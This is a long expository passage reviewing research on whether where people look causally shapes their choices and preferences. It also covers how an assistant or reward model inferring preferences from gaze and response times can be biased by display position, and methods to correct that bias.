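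Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) ran such an experiment in *The Power of Attention*, after a first study that used prompts. Participants in the first study could answer early, and many did. According to Falandays and colleagues, gaze triggered the prompt on only 43% of trials, which made selection a serious problem. In the second study, 100 people saw the answers appear and disappear in a pattern copied from an earlier participant's eye movements. The target was the answer that participant had chosen.

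The new participants chose the target 53% of the time when judging moral statements. The gaze pattern came from someone else's decision, so its timing couldn't depend on when a participant was already leaning towards the target. This makes the 53% better evidence that gaze influences choice than a similar figure from prompting people to choose. There was no effect, however, when participants chose between helping themselves and helping others, for example by carrying a stranger's groceries.

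When researchers fix the viewing times in the meta-analysis's exposure experiments in advance, how long people look at an option doesn't depend on whether they favour it. This makes the 54.1% average from those experiments stronger evidence that looking influences choice than the 53.2% from controlling the last fixation, insofar as the 53.2% comes from experiments that use prompts. Researchers could improve the prompt experiments by using a flash to draw people's eyes to a random option just before asking them to choose. People's last look would then no longer depend on which option they favoured at that moment.

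### Attention, perception and value

Even an experiment that controls what people see may not show that attention increases value. Mormann and Russo (2021) questioned that claim in *Does attention increase the value of choice alternatives?*, and later papers respond to two of their objections. One is that gaze is not the same as attention. Pleskac and colleagues illustrate this with people who choose by reaching for an item. A person's hand moves towards the item just before they choose it, but nobody would conclude that reaching made them like it.

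Pleskac and colleagues also point out that attention changes how things look, for example by making colours seem more saturated. People may therefore choose a snack they have looked at longer simply because they have seen it more clearly.

To address both problems, the team manipulated attention and compared a preference task with a perceptual one. Participants imagined the two fields of dots as ponds and the dots as fish coming to the surface. In the preference task, they chose a pond to fish from and earned points for the fish that surfaced in the next instant. In the perceptual task, they judged which pond had more fish on average. The displays were identical, so a larger effect of attention in the preference task would suggest that attention influences value.

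Moving the red flash from one side to the other changed choices as much as a difference of 11 dots in the preference task and 8 in the perceptual task. However, people in the preference task were less sensitive to the number of dots, so the same change in their choices would correspond to more dots. Multiplying each effect by the sensitivity in that task gives a change of about 16 percentage points in both. The team tried to correct for the difference in sensitivity by comparing 20 pairs of participants with similar sensitivity. The flash still had a slightly larger effect in the preference task, at 10.2 dots compared with 8.2.

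A second experiment, with 63 people, gives clearer evidence. The ponds appeared one at a time in the centre of the screen, so people didn't need to move their eyes between them. Sensitivity was also similar in the two tasks. Increasing a pond's share of viewing time from 33% to 75% affected choices as much as adding 39.3 dots to it in the preference task and 32.9 in the perceptual task.

The result answers the objection about gaze because attention had an effect without eye movements from one option to the other. It also supports an effect on value, but only a small one, since about 84% of the effect in the preference task also appeared when people were judging numbers. The "value" of a pond was only its number of fish, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether looking at chocolate longer makes someone want it more.

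### Changing how much gaze matters

Researchers can also try to change the link between gaze and choice without changing where people look. In *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, Krajbich, Mitsumasu and colleagues (2021) used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right frontal eye field, a brain region that helps control eye movements and attention. They applied the pulses to this region in 23 people and, as a control, to the top of the head in 22 others. Participants then made 180 choices between snacks they had rated almost equally. They liked both snacks a lot in some pairs and only slightly in others.

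Stimulation did not measurably change how long people looked at the snacks. In the control group, looking time was more strongly linked to choice when people liked both snacks a lot, as the aDDM predicts. This increase disappeared in the group with frontal eye field stimulation. The estimated θ was 0.90 in that group and 0.74 in the control group, so the snack out of view lost 10% of its value instead of 26%.

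The evidence for a difference in θ is mixed. The difference was significant when the researchers compared estimates for individuals, but the model's group-level estimates gave only an 89% probability that θ was higher with stimulation. The individual estimates came from a model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. The researchers also didn't record choices before stimulation, so they couldn't check whether the groups already differed.

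Krajbich and colleagues take the result as support for the aDDM, in which gaze amplifies value. But stimulation could also have made people less likely to look at the snack they were starting to favour, which would weaken the link between looking time and choice even if total looking times stayed the same.

Mormann and Russo's other objection is that θ is a good measure of the influence of gaze only if the aDDM describes the decision correctly. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* (Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, 2023) therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on the model, which was how often people chose the snack they had seen last when they had rated both equally.

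Fifty people chose between two snacks. In one condition both snacks stayed on the screen, and in the other each was visible only while the person was looking at it. When both were visible, people were 2.5 times as likely to choose the snack they looked at last as the other one (about 71% of choices). When the other snack was hidden, they were 5 times as likely (about 83%). The aDDM estimates also indicated a stronger effect of gaze when the other snack was hidden, with θ falling from 0.52 to 0.29.

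Hiding the other snack made decisions about half a second slower but barely affected their quality. People chose the higher-rated snack 86.5% of the time with both visible and 87.6% with one hidden. Individual looks were also longer when one snack was hidden. But when Eum and colleagues simulated choices with these longer looks and left θ unchanged, the last-fixation bias hardly grew. Lowering θ reproduced most of the observed increase.

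The doubling applies only to the last look. An extra second spent looking at one snack instead of the other raised the probability of choosing it by 24 percentage points in both conditions. A longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it when both snacks were visible, but not when one was hidden. The fitted aDDM could not explain this.

The measure based on the last look doesn't rely on the aDDM, but it doesn't show what caused the bias. Participants still decided where to look, even though the experimenters controlled what was visible. Some may have looked back at a snack because they had already chosen it. Hiding the snacks gave them an extra reason to look back, since they could see their choice only by looking at it.

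Eum and colleagues suggest that people may be easier to influence on shopping sites that show one product at a time than at a supermarket shelf. If an assistant learned from people at shelves how strongly the last look predicts a choice, its estimate would be wrong for such a site, whatever causes the bias.

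## Whether guiding gaze changes one choice or a lasting preference

Suppose a shop display makes a shopper look longer at the chocolate, and the shopper takes it instead of the nuts. The display has shaped what the shopper wants in at least one of three senses, and establishing each one takes different evidence.

- It may have tipped one close choice. To show this, an experimenter has to direct people's gaze at random and find that their choices change there and then.
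- It may have changed how much the shopper values chocolate from then on. In that case the shopper should still favour the chocolate once the display has gone, wherever it sits on the shelf. Another measure of value, such as the price the shopper would pay, should rise too.
- It may have created a preference where the shopper had none. An experimenter would have to show that the shopper used to pick between the snacks at random and now picks consistently. Equal ratings beforehand aren't enough, because a coarse rating scale can hide a small preference.

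Experiments that control viewing time have shown a small effect on individual choices. Le Pelley and Newell's prompts also seem to have influenced individual choices, since the same people accepted more or less risk depending on which option the current prompt favoured.

### A habit of looking to one side

Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich, in *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice* (2019), gave students a habit of looking to one side of a screen and then had them choose snacks. The students first spent about eight minutes on 200 searches for a T among 12 Ls. For each student, the T was on the same side in 75% of the searches, and students found it about half a second faster there. They then made 130 choices between snacks they had rated within a point of each other. Each snack's side was random, and students could look anywhere for as long as they liked.

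Across four experiments, students chose the snack on the trained side slightly more often, in about 51% of choices between equally rated snacks when the data were pooled. Among the fifth of students with the strongest search habit, the share was about 52.3%. The largest experiment, which the team had preregistered, found no significant bias. The paper describes the bias as 332 times more likely to exist than not, but that figure seems to compare a bias towards the trained side with a bias away from it, so it is weak evidence on whether the bias is zero. A conventional test on the pooled data gave p = 0.005.

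The fourth experiment tracked the eye movements of 35 students. They looked first at the trained side on roughly 58% of choices and were more likely to choose the snack they saw first, but their total looking times showed no bias. Such a small effect is consistent with the meta-analysis of manipulated gaze, which found no clear effect of controlling the first fixation.

The bias did not fade over the 130 choices, but it was no longer detectable after students did another 200 searches with the sides reversed. It favored whichever snack appeared on the trained side of the screen. Chocolate was chosen more often when it appeared on that side and less often when it appeared on the other, so nobody came to value chocolate more. A habit of looking to one side can therefore bias a whole series of choices toward that side without changing what people want.

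Training people to look towards a particular colour has given similarly inconsistent results. In *Attentional capture by signals of reward influences value-based decision-making*, people did a search task in which colours signalled large or small rewards, then chose between snacks paired with those colours. One experiment found a small bias towards snacks with the high-reward colour, but the bias did not persist when the design changed.

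### Training that lasts for months

Cue-approach training changes choices between particular items, and the change lasts much longer. In the first experiments, published in 2014, hungry people bid up to $3 for each of 60 snacks. They then saw pictures of the snacks one at a time, for a second each. About a quarter of the snacks always came with a tone, which sounded roughly three-quarters of a second after the picture appeared and meant people had to press a button before it vanished. They saw every snack between 8 and 16 times and got no reward for pressing. Finally, they chose one snack from each of several pairs. They had bid similar amounts for both snacks in a pair, but only one had come with the tone.

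The 102 people in the four main samples chose the trained snack 63% of the time when they had bid a lot for both snacks, and 55% when they had bid little. *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity* reports that more than 30 samples from several laboratories have since shown the effect for well-liked items.

Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018), in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism*, ran ten more experiments with 255 people and invited those in five of them back. These are the results for items people already liked:

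| Items and cue | Average delay | People who returned | Chose trained item at first | Chose trained item at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, tone | 33 days | 18 of 25 | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Snacks, visual pattern | 52 days | 21 of 25 | 61.7% | 56.9% |
| Snacks, unpleasant tone | 62 days | 14 of 25 | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Abstract art, tone (shorter training) | 116 days | 14 of 25 | 66.3% | 56.7% (not significant) |
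| Abstract art, tone (longer training) | 184 days | 16 of 25 | 62.0% | 60.8% |

The training did not work with unpleasant pictures in either of two experiments. Its schedule may also matter. In *Spacing of cue-approach training leads to better maintenance of behavioral change*, Bakkour, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018) found that training spread over two days shifted food choices for a month.

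*Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues, 2025) has the longest follow-up. After about 13 months, people still chose the trained snacks roughly 57% of the time, but only 15 of the original 56 came back, partly because of the pandemic. A second group, trained with a cue that showed how much money they might win, favoured the trained snacks on the day of training but not about six weeks later.

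### Whether gaze did the work

People saw trained and untrained snacks equally often and for equally long, so extra exposure can't explain the effect. People who heard the tone but didn't press the button showed no preference for the trained snacks afterwards, and neither did people who pressed for every snack except those with the tone. Salomon and colleagues describe further experiments in which pressing without a cue had no effect, and neither did a cue that left people a full second to respond. The training seems to work only with both a cue and a hurried response.

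The 2014 team also checked how long people looked at each snack during training and found no difference between trained and untrained ones. But the eye-tracking data came from groups in which the training had no significant effect on choices, so people may have looked longer at the trained snacks in the groups where it worked.

After training, people spent 32% of the decision looking at a trained snack they rejected, compared with 28% for an untrained snack they rejected. So training may influence choices partly by drawing the eyes to particular items, much as Gwinn and colleagues' search task drew them to one side.

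It is less clear whether people also came to value the trained snacks more. In a second auction, held after the choices, their bids for well-liked trained snacks fell about 12 cents less than bids for untrained ones. But when another group bid again without choosing first, the training had no significant effect on their bids. Choosing a snack may itself have made people value it more, although the difference between this group and the four main samples combined was not significant either.

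The follow-ups raise a similar problem, because Salomon and colleagues showed people the same pairs again. People who had chosen the trained item both times in the first session chose it on 75–82% of trials months later, while those who had never chosen it did so on 24–35%. Either stable tastes or memory of the earlier choices could produce this pattern. To separate the two, researchers could have some participants make their first choices only at the follow-up.

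Cue-approach training is therefore good evidence that a brief procedure can change choices between particular items for months, but poor evidence that looking longer at an item has that effect.

### Exposure and anticipation

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people like unfamiliar words, symbols and faces more after seeing them repeatedly, which is called the mere exposure effect. The effect has replicated well. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure explained about 7% of the variation in liking. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues found that liking tends to rise and then fall as the number of exposures increases.

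Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing that a preference can be created, since people had no history with the symbols. But they may have liked some shapes more than others at first sight. The experiments also varied how often people saw something, not how long they looked at it while choosing. A shopper has probably seen a familiar chocolate bar hundreds of times, so one more second of looking is unlikely to matter much.

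Gaze may also affect how strongly an animal anticipates a reward when it has nothing to choose. McGinty (2019), in *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value*, showed two monkeys coloured cues for four seconds before giving them zero, one or three drops of juice. The monkeys' eye movements had no effect on how much juice they got, but the longer they looked at a cue, the more they tended to lick in anticipation later in the same trial. The correlation was 0.29 in the clearest case, where looking preceded licking by about a quarter of a second.

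One monkey showed the link in three of nine combinations of cue and display, and the other showed it in seven. In some trials with the second monkey, licking predicted later looking about as well as looking predicted later licking. McGinty did not control where the monkeys looked, so a passing rise in appetite could have caused both the looking and the licking. The study measured licking only within each trial, so it provides no evidence of a lasting change in how much the monkeys valued a cue.

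### Stable or constructed preferences

We can say that gaze changed what someone wanted only if we assume they wanted something definite beforehand. The drift-diffusion model includes this assumption and treats variation in choices as noise. Suppose a shopper chooses chocolate over nuts on 54% of trips when they look longer at the chocolate, and on 46% when they look longer at the nuts. If the shopper's preferences are stable, they like the two snacks equally, and gaze is another source of error that balanced viewing would remove.

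The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. In experiments from 1971 onwards, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Most reversals went in this direction, whereas random error should produce about as many in each. Kim, Seligman and Kable reported in 2012 that people looked more at the probabilities when choosing between bets and more at the amounts when pricing them.

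A defender of stable preferences could reply that choosing and pricing both measure the same underlying value, each with its own bias. That may be right, but we would then need to know which method is less biased, and we can't determine that from the conflicting answers.

The dispute matters mainly when a shopper likes two options about equally. If a shopper would take chocolate over raisins wherever they looked and however we asked, both sides can agree that the shopper prefers chocolate. If the choice is between chocolate and nuts, and it is close, someone who believes in stable preferences would keep looking for the true order, while Lichtenstein and Slovic's view allows that there may be no true order until the shopper has to choose.

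### Bernheim and Rangel's proposal

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way of judging what is better for someone that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They describe each choice by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is for the person. Examples include which option is the default and whether someone has just mentioned an arbitrary number. Option x ranks above option y if:

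in every situation (X, d) where both x and y are available, the person does not choose y

If the person chooses x under one condition and y under another, neither ranks above the other.

To decide what counts as an ancillary condition, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. If a friend picks a snack for the shopper, the snack tastes the same, so taste belongs to the option. But how long the shopper looked before choosing no longer applies, so it is an ancillary condition. Hunger is not one, because it affects how much the shopper will enjoy the food.

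The rule can't produce a circular ranking. Suppose chocolate ranked above nuts, nuts above raisins and raisins above chocolate. A shopper offered all three could not choose nuts, because chocolate is available and ranks higher, and the same reasoning excludes the other two. But the shopper has to choose something, so this ranking is impossible.

Suppose the shopper takes whichever they looked at longer, the chocolate or the nuts. The rule then ranks neither above the other, and neither choice is a mistake. By this standard, a display that moves the shopper from nuts to chocolate hasn't made them better or worse off. But if the shopper takes chocolate over raisins wherever they look, the rule ranks chocolate higher.

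The students in the original snack experiment fairly often chose the lower-rated snack, so a rule that ranks one snack above another only if the person never chooses the other would rank very few pairs. One adjustment is to rank a snack higher if the person chooses it more than half the time under every condition, but the rankings are then no longer guaranteed to be free of cycles.

With that adjustment, the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) shows which pairs gaze leaves unranked. The less valued snack can win most choices only if its value is more than θ times that of the other, where θ is the attention discount. Take nuts worth 4:

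- With θ = 0.3, from the original snack experiment, gaze could reverse the choice for any less valued snack worth more than 1.2. Chocolate worth 3 and the nuts are therefore unranked.
- With θ = 0.86, the rough figure that matches experiments controlling viewing time, gaze could reverse it only for snacks worth more than 3.44. The nuts rank above the chocolate.

So what is better for the shopper depends on how much of the link between gaze and choice is causal. If people mostly look at what they have already chosen, gaze leaves far fewer pairs of options unranked than a model fitted to data from people looking freely would predict.

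### When a longer look teaches something true

Suppose the shopper loves honey-roasted nuts but usually takes the chocolate. One day the shopper looks at the nuts for longer, notices that they are honey-roasted, and takes them instead. It seems wrong to treat this reversal like the others, because it came from noticing a relevant fact that the shopper had previously missed.

Bernheim and Rangel count the information available to a person as part of the set of options. If the label was hidden on earlier trips, the choices don't conflict, because by that definition the shopper faced a different set of options. But if the label was always visible, the available information stayed the same and only where the shopper looked changed. Taken literally, the rule would then leave the snacks unranked.

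The framework lets us exclude some choices from the comparison, such as those made when a person is confused. If we exclude the choices the shopper made without reading the label, the nuts rank higher. But this requires judging that those earlier choices were mistaken, and we can't determine that from the choices alone.

Researchers could test this by telling the shopper that the nuts are honey-roasted, then varying how long the shopper looks at each snack. If looking time no longer affects the choice, the longer look probably worked by informing the shopper. If it still does, looking affects the choice in some other way. The distinction may not always be this clear, since in Callaway's model every look provides evidence about how good a snack is. If that model is right, looking longer usually teaches people something, even when they couldn't say what.

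### Leaving choices unranked

The rule may leave too many choices unranked to be useful. Gaze is only one condition that can reverse a choice. The side of the shelf, the default, time pressure and an hour of cue-approach training can do so too, and fewer pairs of options will keep the same ranking under all these conditions. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if we compare choices across all conceivable situations, inconsistencies could make choice nearly useless as a guide.

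They answer with a proof that another rule can rank a pair theirs leaves unranked only if it sometimes declares a person's own choice to be a mistake. Anyone who wants a fuller ranking therefore has to say which choices don't count, and why. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later defence of the approach, adds that behaviour is usually coherent enough for the rule to be useful.

That defence is plausible for gaze alone, because controlling how long people look changes their choices by only a few percentage points, and mostly when they like the options about equally. It is weaker for cue-approach training, which raised the share of choices going to the trained snack from 50% to about 63% when the two snacks were similarly valued. The training also may not be an ancillary condition. It would have changed what is good for people if they now enjoy the trained snacks more, but not if it only draws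 their eyes or hands to them. Choices and bids can't settle this, because neither measures how much people enjoy eating the snacks.

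## When gaze misleads an assistant about preferences, and how to correct for it

An assistant that only watches a shopper, without changing anything the shopper sees, can still learn the wrong preferences. The argument for this has two premises:

1. The assistant infers value from gaze, or from choices that gaze has influenced.
2. Gaze depends partly on things other than value, such as which side of the shelf a snack is on.

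If both are true, the assistant's estimate of what the shopper values partly reflects how the shelf is arranged. This also depends on the other influences not canceling out over many trips and on the assistant not correcting for them. If the chocolate is always on the left, it has the same advantage on every trip, so watching more trips only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong estimate.

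The first premise is true of some reward models by design. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that receives gaze features for each part of an answer along with the text. If gaze influences choices, the premise also applies to assistants that don't record gaze, because any reward model trained on side-by-side comparisons learns some of that influence. Experiments that control where people look suggest that the effect of gaze on choices is small and matters mostly for close choices.

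The second premise has strong support for first looks, which went to the left snack 74% of the time in one data set, but weaker support for total looking time. In Gwinn and colleagues' study, students looked first at the side they had learned to search, but did not look at it longer overall. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) also describes people choosing among three snacks who looked longer at the ones they valued more. So gaze can carry information about value, and how badly it misleads depends on how much the display changes looking time.

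### How the error depends on the cause of the look

The earlier shopper puts the snack they prefer in the basket on 90% of trips. On this trip, they take the chocolate. The assistant had no idea beforehand which snack they preferred, so it can now be 90% sure that they prefer the chocolate. It also recorded them looking at the chocolate, and how much that should change its estimate depends on why they looked.

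If value draws gaze, the early look is new evidence. It went to the preferred snack on 75% of trips, independently of the choice, so it raises the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, and the assistant can be 96% sure.

If the shopper looked because they had already chosen, the look adds no evidence beyond the choice itself. The late look in the earlier example went to the preferred snack on 71% of trips, but only because it followed the choice. An assistant that treated the look as independent evidence would count the choice twice. It would multiply its 9:1 odds by about 2.4 and also become 96% sure, when it should have stayed at 90%.

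If gaze influences choice, a long look at the chocolate makes the choice weaker evidence. Suppose one snack is worth 3 and the other 4, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. With the fitted values from the original snack experiment, including an attention discount (θ) of 0.3, this is how sure it can be that the chocolate is the better one after the shopper takes it:

| Chocolate's gaze share | Chance that the shopper values the chocolate more |
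|---|---|
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 56% |

An assistant that treats a long look as a sign of liking would adjust its estimate in the wrong direction.

Finally, if the shopper looked at the chocolate only because it was on the left, the assistant should ignore the look when inferring what the shopper wants. If being on the left also made the shopper more likely to take the chocolate, the assistant should give the choice less weight too.

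### Two equally good snacks

We can work out the size of the error when position influences choice through gaze. Suppose the chocolate on the left and the nuts on the right are both worth 5, and the left side gets 60% of the shopper's gaze whatever is on it. The 60% is an assumption, not a measurement. With θ = 0.3, the average drift is proportional to

0.6 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 5 − 5) = 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.70

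and the shopper takes the chocolate on 1 / (1 + e^(−0.70)) = 67% of trips.

An observer who knows the model but assumes the person looks at both options for equal time would expect a difference in value of D to produce an average drift of 0.5 × (1 + 0.3) × D = 0.65 × D. To explain the 67%, this observer would infer a difference of 0.70 / 0.65 ≈ 1.1 rating points, although the true difference is zero.

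The error grows with how much the shopper likes both snacks. It would be 0.2 points if both were worth 1, and 1.9 if both were worth 9. The assistant would therefore be worst at ranking the shopper's favourites. If attention adds a fixed boost instead of multiplying value, the error is the same for every pair.

It also depends heavily on θ. Keeping everything else the same:

| θ | Where the value comes from | Chance of taking the left snack | Inferred difference in value |
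|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Group fit, original snack experiment | 67% | 1.1 |
| 0.52 | Average of individual fits, same experiment | 62% | 0.6 |
| 0.77 | Lottery experiment with brain imaging | 56% | 0.3 |
| 0.86 | Rough match to experiments controlling viewing time | 53% | 0.2 |

In the meta-analysis of experiments that controlled viewing time or the last look, people chose the target 53–54% of the time. So an error of 1.1 points is probably closer to the worst case than to a typical one.

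In the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM), the drift changes with each look, but these calculations use its average over the trial. That is reasonable for a rough prediction, but not for estimating θ from recordings. Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that estimates based on this average can converge to the wrong value, however many trials there are. One problem is that the average depends on when the person decided, which the model is supposed to predict.

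In the simplest example, evidence drifts towards a single bound at a rate of 1 for half a second, and then only noise moves it. From 10,000 simulated trials, the shortcut gave an estimated rate of 2.6, while the full calculation gave 1.0.

In simulations of the aDDM, the shortcut made θ too low, so gaze seemed to matter more than it did. It could also reverse a comparison between two groups. In one case, the true θ was 0.30 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, and the first group's ratings varied more widely. With the shortcut, a standard test wrongly showed a higher θ in the first group in 69 of 200 simulations, although its error rate should have been at most 5%.

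Liu and colleagues list Sepulveda and colleagues among the many teams that have used some form of the shortcut. They don't think its use necessarily overturns earlier qualitative findings. It also doesn't affect the original estimate of 0.3, because Krajbich and colleagues simulated the full model.

### Swapping positions

The simplest way to correct for position is to put each snack on each side equally often. The shopper takes the chocolate on 67% of trips when it is on the left and 33% when it is on the right, although the two snacks are equally good. If the snacks swap sides at random, the average is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference.

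When the snacks differ in value, the assistant's estimate depends on how it combines the choices from the two sides. Suppose the chocolate is worth 6 and the nuts 5, again with θ = 0.3. The shopper takes the chocolate on 81% of trips when it is on the left and 47% when it is on the right. If the assistant averages these percentages, it gets 64% and infers a difference of 0.87 points. If it first works out the difference for each side, it gets 2.18 and −0.18, which average to the true difference of 1.

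Swapping the snacks' positions corrects for the bias toward looking left only if that bias is equally strong whatever is on the left. It also doesn't correct for the effect of a bright wrapper, because the wrapper moves with the snack. An assistant in a pair of glasses can't rearrange a shop, though it may see the same snacks in different places in other shops.

Research on search engines shows how much an assistant would need to vary the positions of options. People tend to click results near the top of the page, so companies often train two neural networks together. One uses a result's content to predict how relevant it is, and the other uses features such as its position to predict whether people will look at it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) reports that such a pair can separate relevance from position only if the data connect all the positions through results that have appeared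 in more than one place.

On a shelf with three places, an assistant could separate a snack's appeal from the advantage of its position if the nuts appeared both on the left and in the middle, and the raisins both in the middle and on the right. If the chocolate is always on the left and nothing else is ever there, no amount of data can separate the two.

### Reweighting by the chance of being seen

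Another approach from search engines leaves the positions alone and reweights the clicks. Joachims and colleagues proposed it in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), which lists both clicks and dwell times as signals that position can bias. As *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains, the method assumes that people see a result with some probability, called its propensity, and then click it if they judge it relevant. Each click gets a weight of 1 / propensity.

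*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) gives a simple formula for the propensity:

propensity = (1 / rank)^η

The constant η sets how strongly position matters. If η is 1, people always see the first result and see the fourth a quarter of the time. A result relevant to 40% of searchers then gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place. In fourth place it gets only 10, but each counts four times, so the total is still 40. With the right propensities, a system trained this way learns what it would have learned from true relevance labels.

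Propensities, the chances that people look at each position, are hard to estimate. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that propensities learned from real search clicks did not fall steadily with position, perhaps because the data also contained invalid clicks and other biases. The team instead used fixed weights based on how often people clicked at each position, rising from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. Weighting each result by its position raised to the power η, with η = 1, would have given the tenth a weight of 10. But click rates are an imperfect substitute for propensities. If the search engine already puts the best results first, click rates fall with position partly because the results get worse.

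An eye tracker would help with this problem on a long shelf by showing which snacks the shopper never looked at, so that an assistant doesn't treat them as rejected. But reweighting assumes that looking matters only because people have to see something before they can choose it. A shopper comparing two snacks usually sees both, so the weights would be about equal and the correction would do almost nothing. In the aDDM, gaze keeps influencing the choice even after the shopper has seen both.

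If the assistant learns from looking time, it could divide each snack's gaze share by the average share for its position. For the two equally good snacks, 60% / 60% and 40% / 40% both equal 1, so the left side's advantage disappears. But if the shop always puts popular snacks on the left, the average for that side includes their popularity, and the correction also removes some of the real preference.

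### Fitting gaze, choices and response times together

An assistant that records gaze could also fit the aDDM to the looks, choices and response times together, then estimate what the shopper would choose if they looked at both snacks equally. Fitting the full model to large data sets used to take days or weeks, because the drift changes at different moments on every trial.

Liu, Fengler and colleagues made this much faster in *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models* (2025) by splitting each trial into looks. The drift is constant during each look, so known formulas give the chance that the score reaches a bound and the likely scores if it doesn't. The next look starts from those scores. In a realistic aDDM example, calculating the probability of one response takes microseconds.

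If the aDDM is correct, the assistant can tell which snack the shopper values more without knowing θ. Take the earlier chocolate worth 3 and nuts worth 4. With θ = 0.3, the drift was proportional to +1.8 during looks at the chocolate and −3.1 during looks at the nuts. The sum is

1.8 − 3.1 = −1.3 = (1 + θ) × (3 − 4)

This is negative for any θ between 0 and 1, so the nuts are better. A fixed boost to whichever snack the shopper is looking at would also cancel out. But the assistant needs θ to find out how much better the nuts are.

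Researchers disagree on how easy θ is to recover. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the full calculation came close to the true value with as few as 100 trials. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained two neural estimators on simulated aDDM data. Both recovered most of the other parameters, but neither reliably recovered θ, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the design they simulated. An assistant has a harder task than Liu and colleagues' method because it also has to estimate the ratings of both options, which their method was given.

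A larger problem is that the assistant will overcorrect if the shopper looked at an item because they were coming to prefer it or had already chosen it. Any aDDM fitted to looks people chose freely has this problem. The assistant will also overcorrect if it takes its θ from the averaging shortcut.

A better model would also explain why people look where they do. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* proposes using such models in robotics. In Callaway's model, people look at snacks to learn how good each one is. A robot with a model like this could work backwards to infer which values would make the observed looks sensible.

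The closest work seems to be *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), which uses both signals to learn preferences between options with several criteria. No published study appears to have used the aDDM to correct an AI assistant's estimates and then checked the corrected estimates against separately measured preferences.

### Setting aside the last second

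To deal with post-decision gaze, an assistant could ignore gaze from the last second before each choice. This assumes that people respond within a second of deciding. In Zylberberg and colleagues' model, the hand responds about half a second after the decision, so a second would usually be enough. It would be too short for a shopper who decides at once but has to wait for someone to move out of the way.

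Ignoring the last second of gaze may also remove looks made while the shopper was still deciding. A choice that takes 1.5 seconds would leave only half a second of data. Even in the much longer image comparisons that Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded, gaze was split almost evenly until the last second, so the assistant could be left with no signal. Losing the signal would at least show that the assistant had been relying on late looks.

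This correction doesn't help with the other causes of error. The snack on the left still gets 60% of the remaining gaze. And if looking influences choice, the chosen snack will also have received more of the earlier looks, as it did for the shopper who took whichever snack got four looks ahead.

### Response times as a sign of strength

A choice shows which option someone took but not how strongly they preferred it. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to fill this gap, based on the ordinary drift-diffusion model. If choosing the left option counts as +1 and the right as −1, then over many choices between the same two options

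average choice / average decision time = u / a

Let u be the difference in value and a the distance to each bound. With a = 1 and one unit of noise per second, people choose the better option 98% of the time if u = 2 and 99.8% if u = 3. Telling these apart would take hundreds of choices. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 seconds to 0.33, which is much easier to detect. Response times add little information when preferences are weak.

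The paper tests the method on three data sets, including the original snack experiment. The researchers fitted the model to each participant, used it to simulate new choices, and measured how often an algorithm found the participant's best option in a limited time. Errors were consistently lower when the algorithm used response times. Using the whole response time, including the time taken to see the options and move, made little difference.

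The snack data included eye movements, but the fitted model had no gaze term. Gaze therefore couldn't influence the simulated people's choices, and the test can't show how well the method works when it does. The paper suggests that later work could use eye tracking to monitor attention and filter out unreliable responses.

Response times would not correct the error for the two equally good snacks. Under the averaging shortcut, a shopper who looks left 60% of the time makes the same choices at the same speeds as one who looks equally at both but values the left one 1.1 points more. People also tend to choose faster between two snacks they like a lot, so an assistant could mistake a slight preference between two favourites for a strong one.

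Some people respond more slowly than others, and some comparisons take longer to read, so Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank response times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. In tests with simulated response times, their reward model matched the standard method using 61–83% of the data. A developer could also group comparisons by which side the chosen option was on. That would remove the effect of position on speed, but not its effect on which option people chose.

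*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in estimating response times don't bias the learned rewards. In tests on image preferences, the method outperformed training on choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to every new kind of user from examples of their choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof assumes that drift depends only on how much better one answer is than the other, so it doesn't cover people whose drift also depends on where they look.

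### Whether watching is enough

The equal-snacks example raises the more general question of whether an assistant could ever discover a bias like this just by watching. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study this question in *From Observation to Intervention* for users who misjudge their own experiences. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, learns from how each pick turns out, and increasingly picks what seems best, while an observer sees only the picks.

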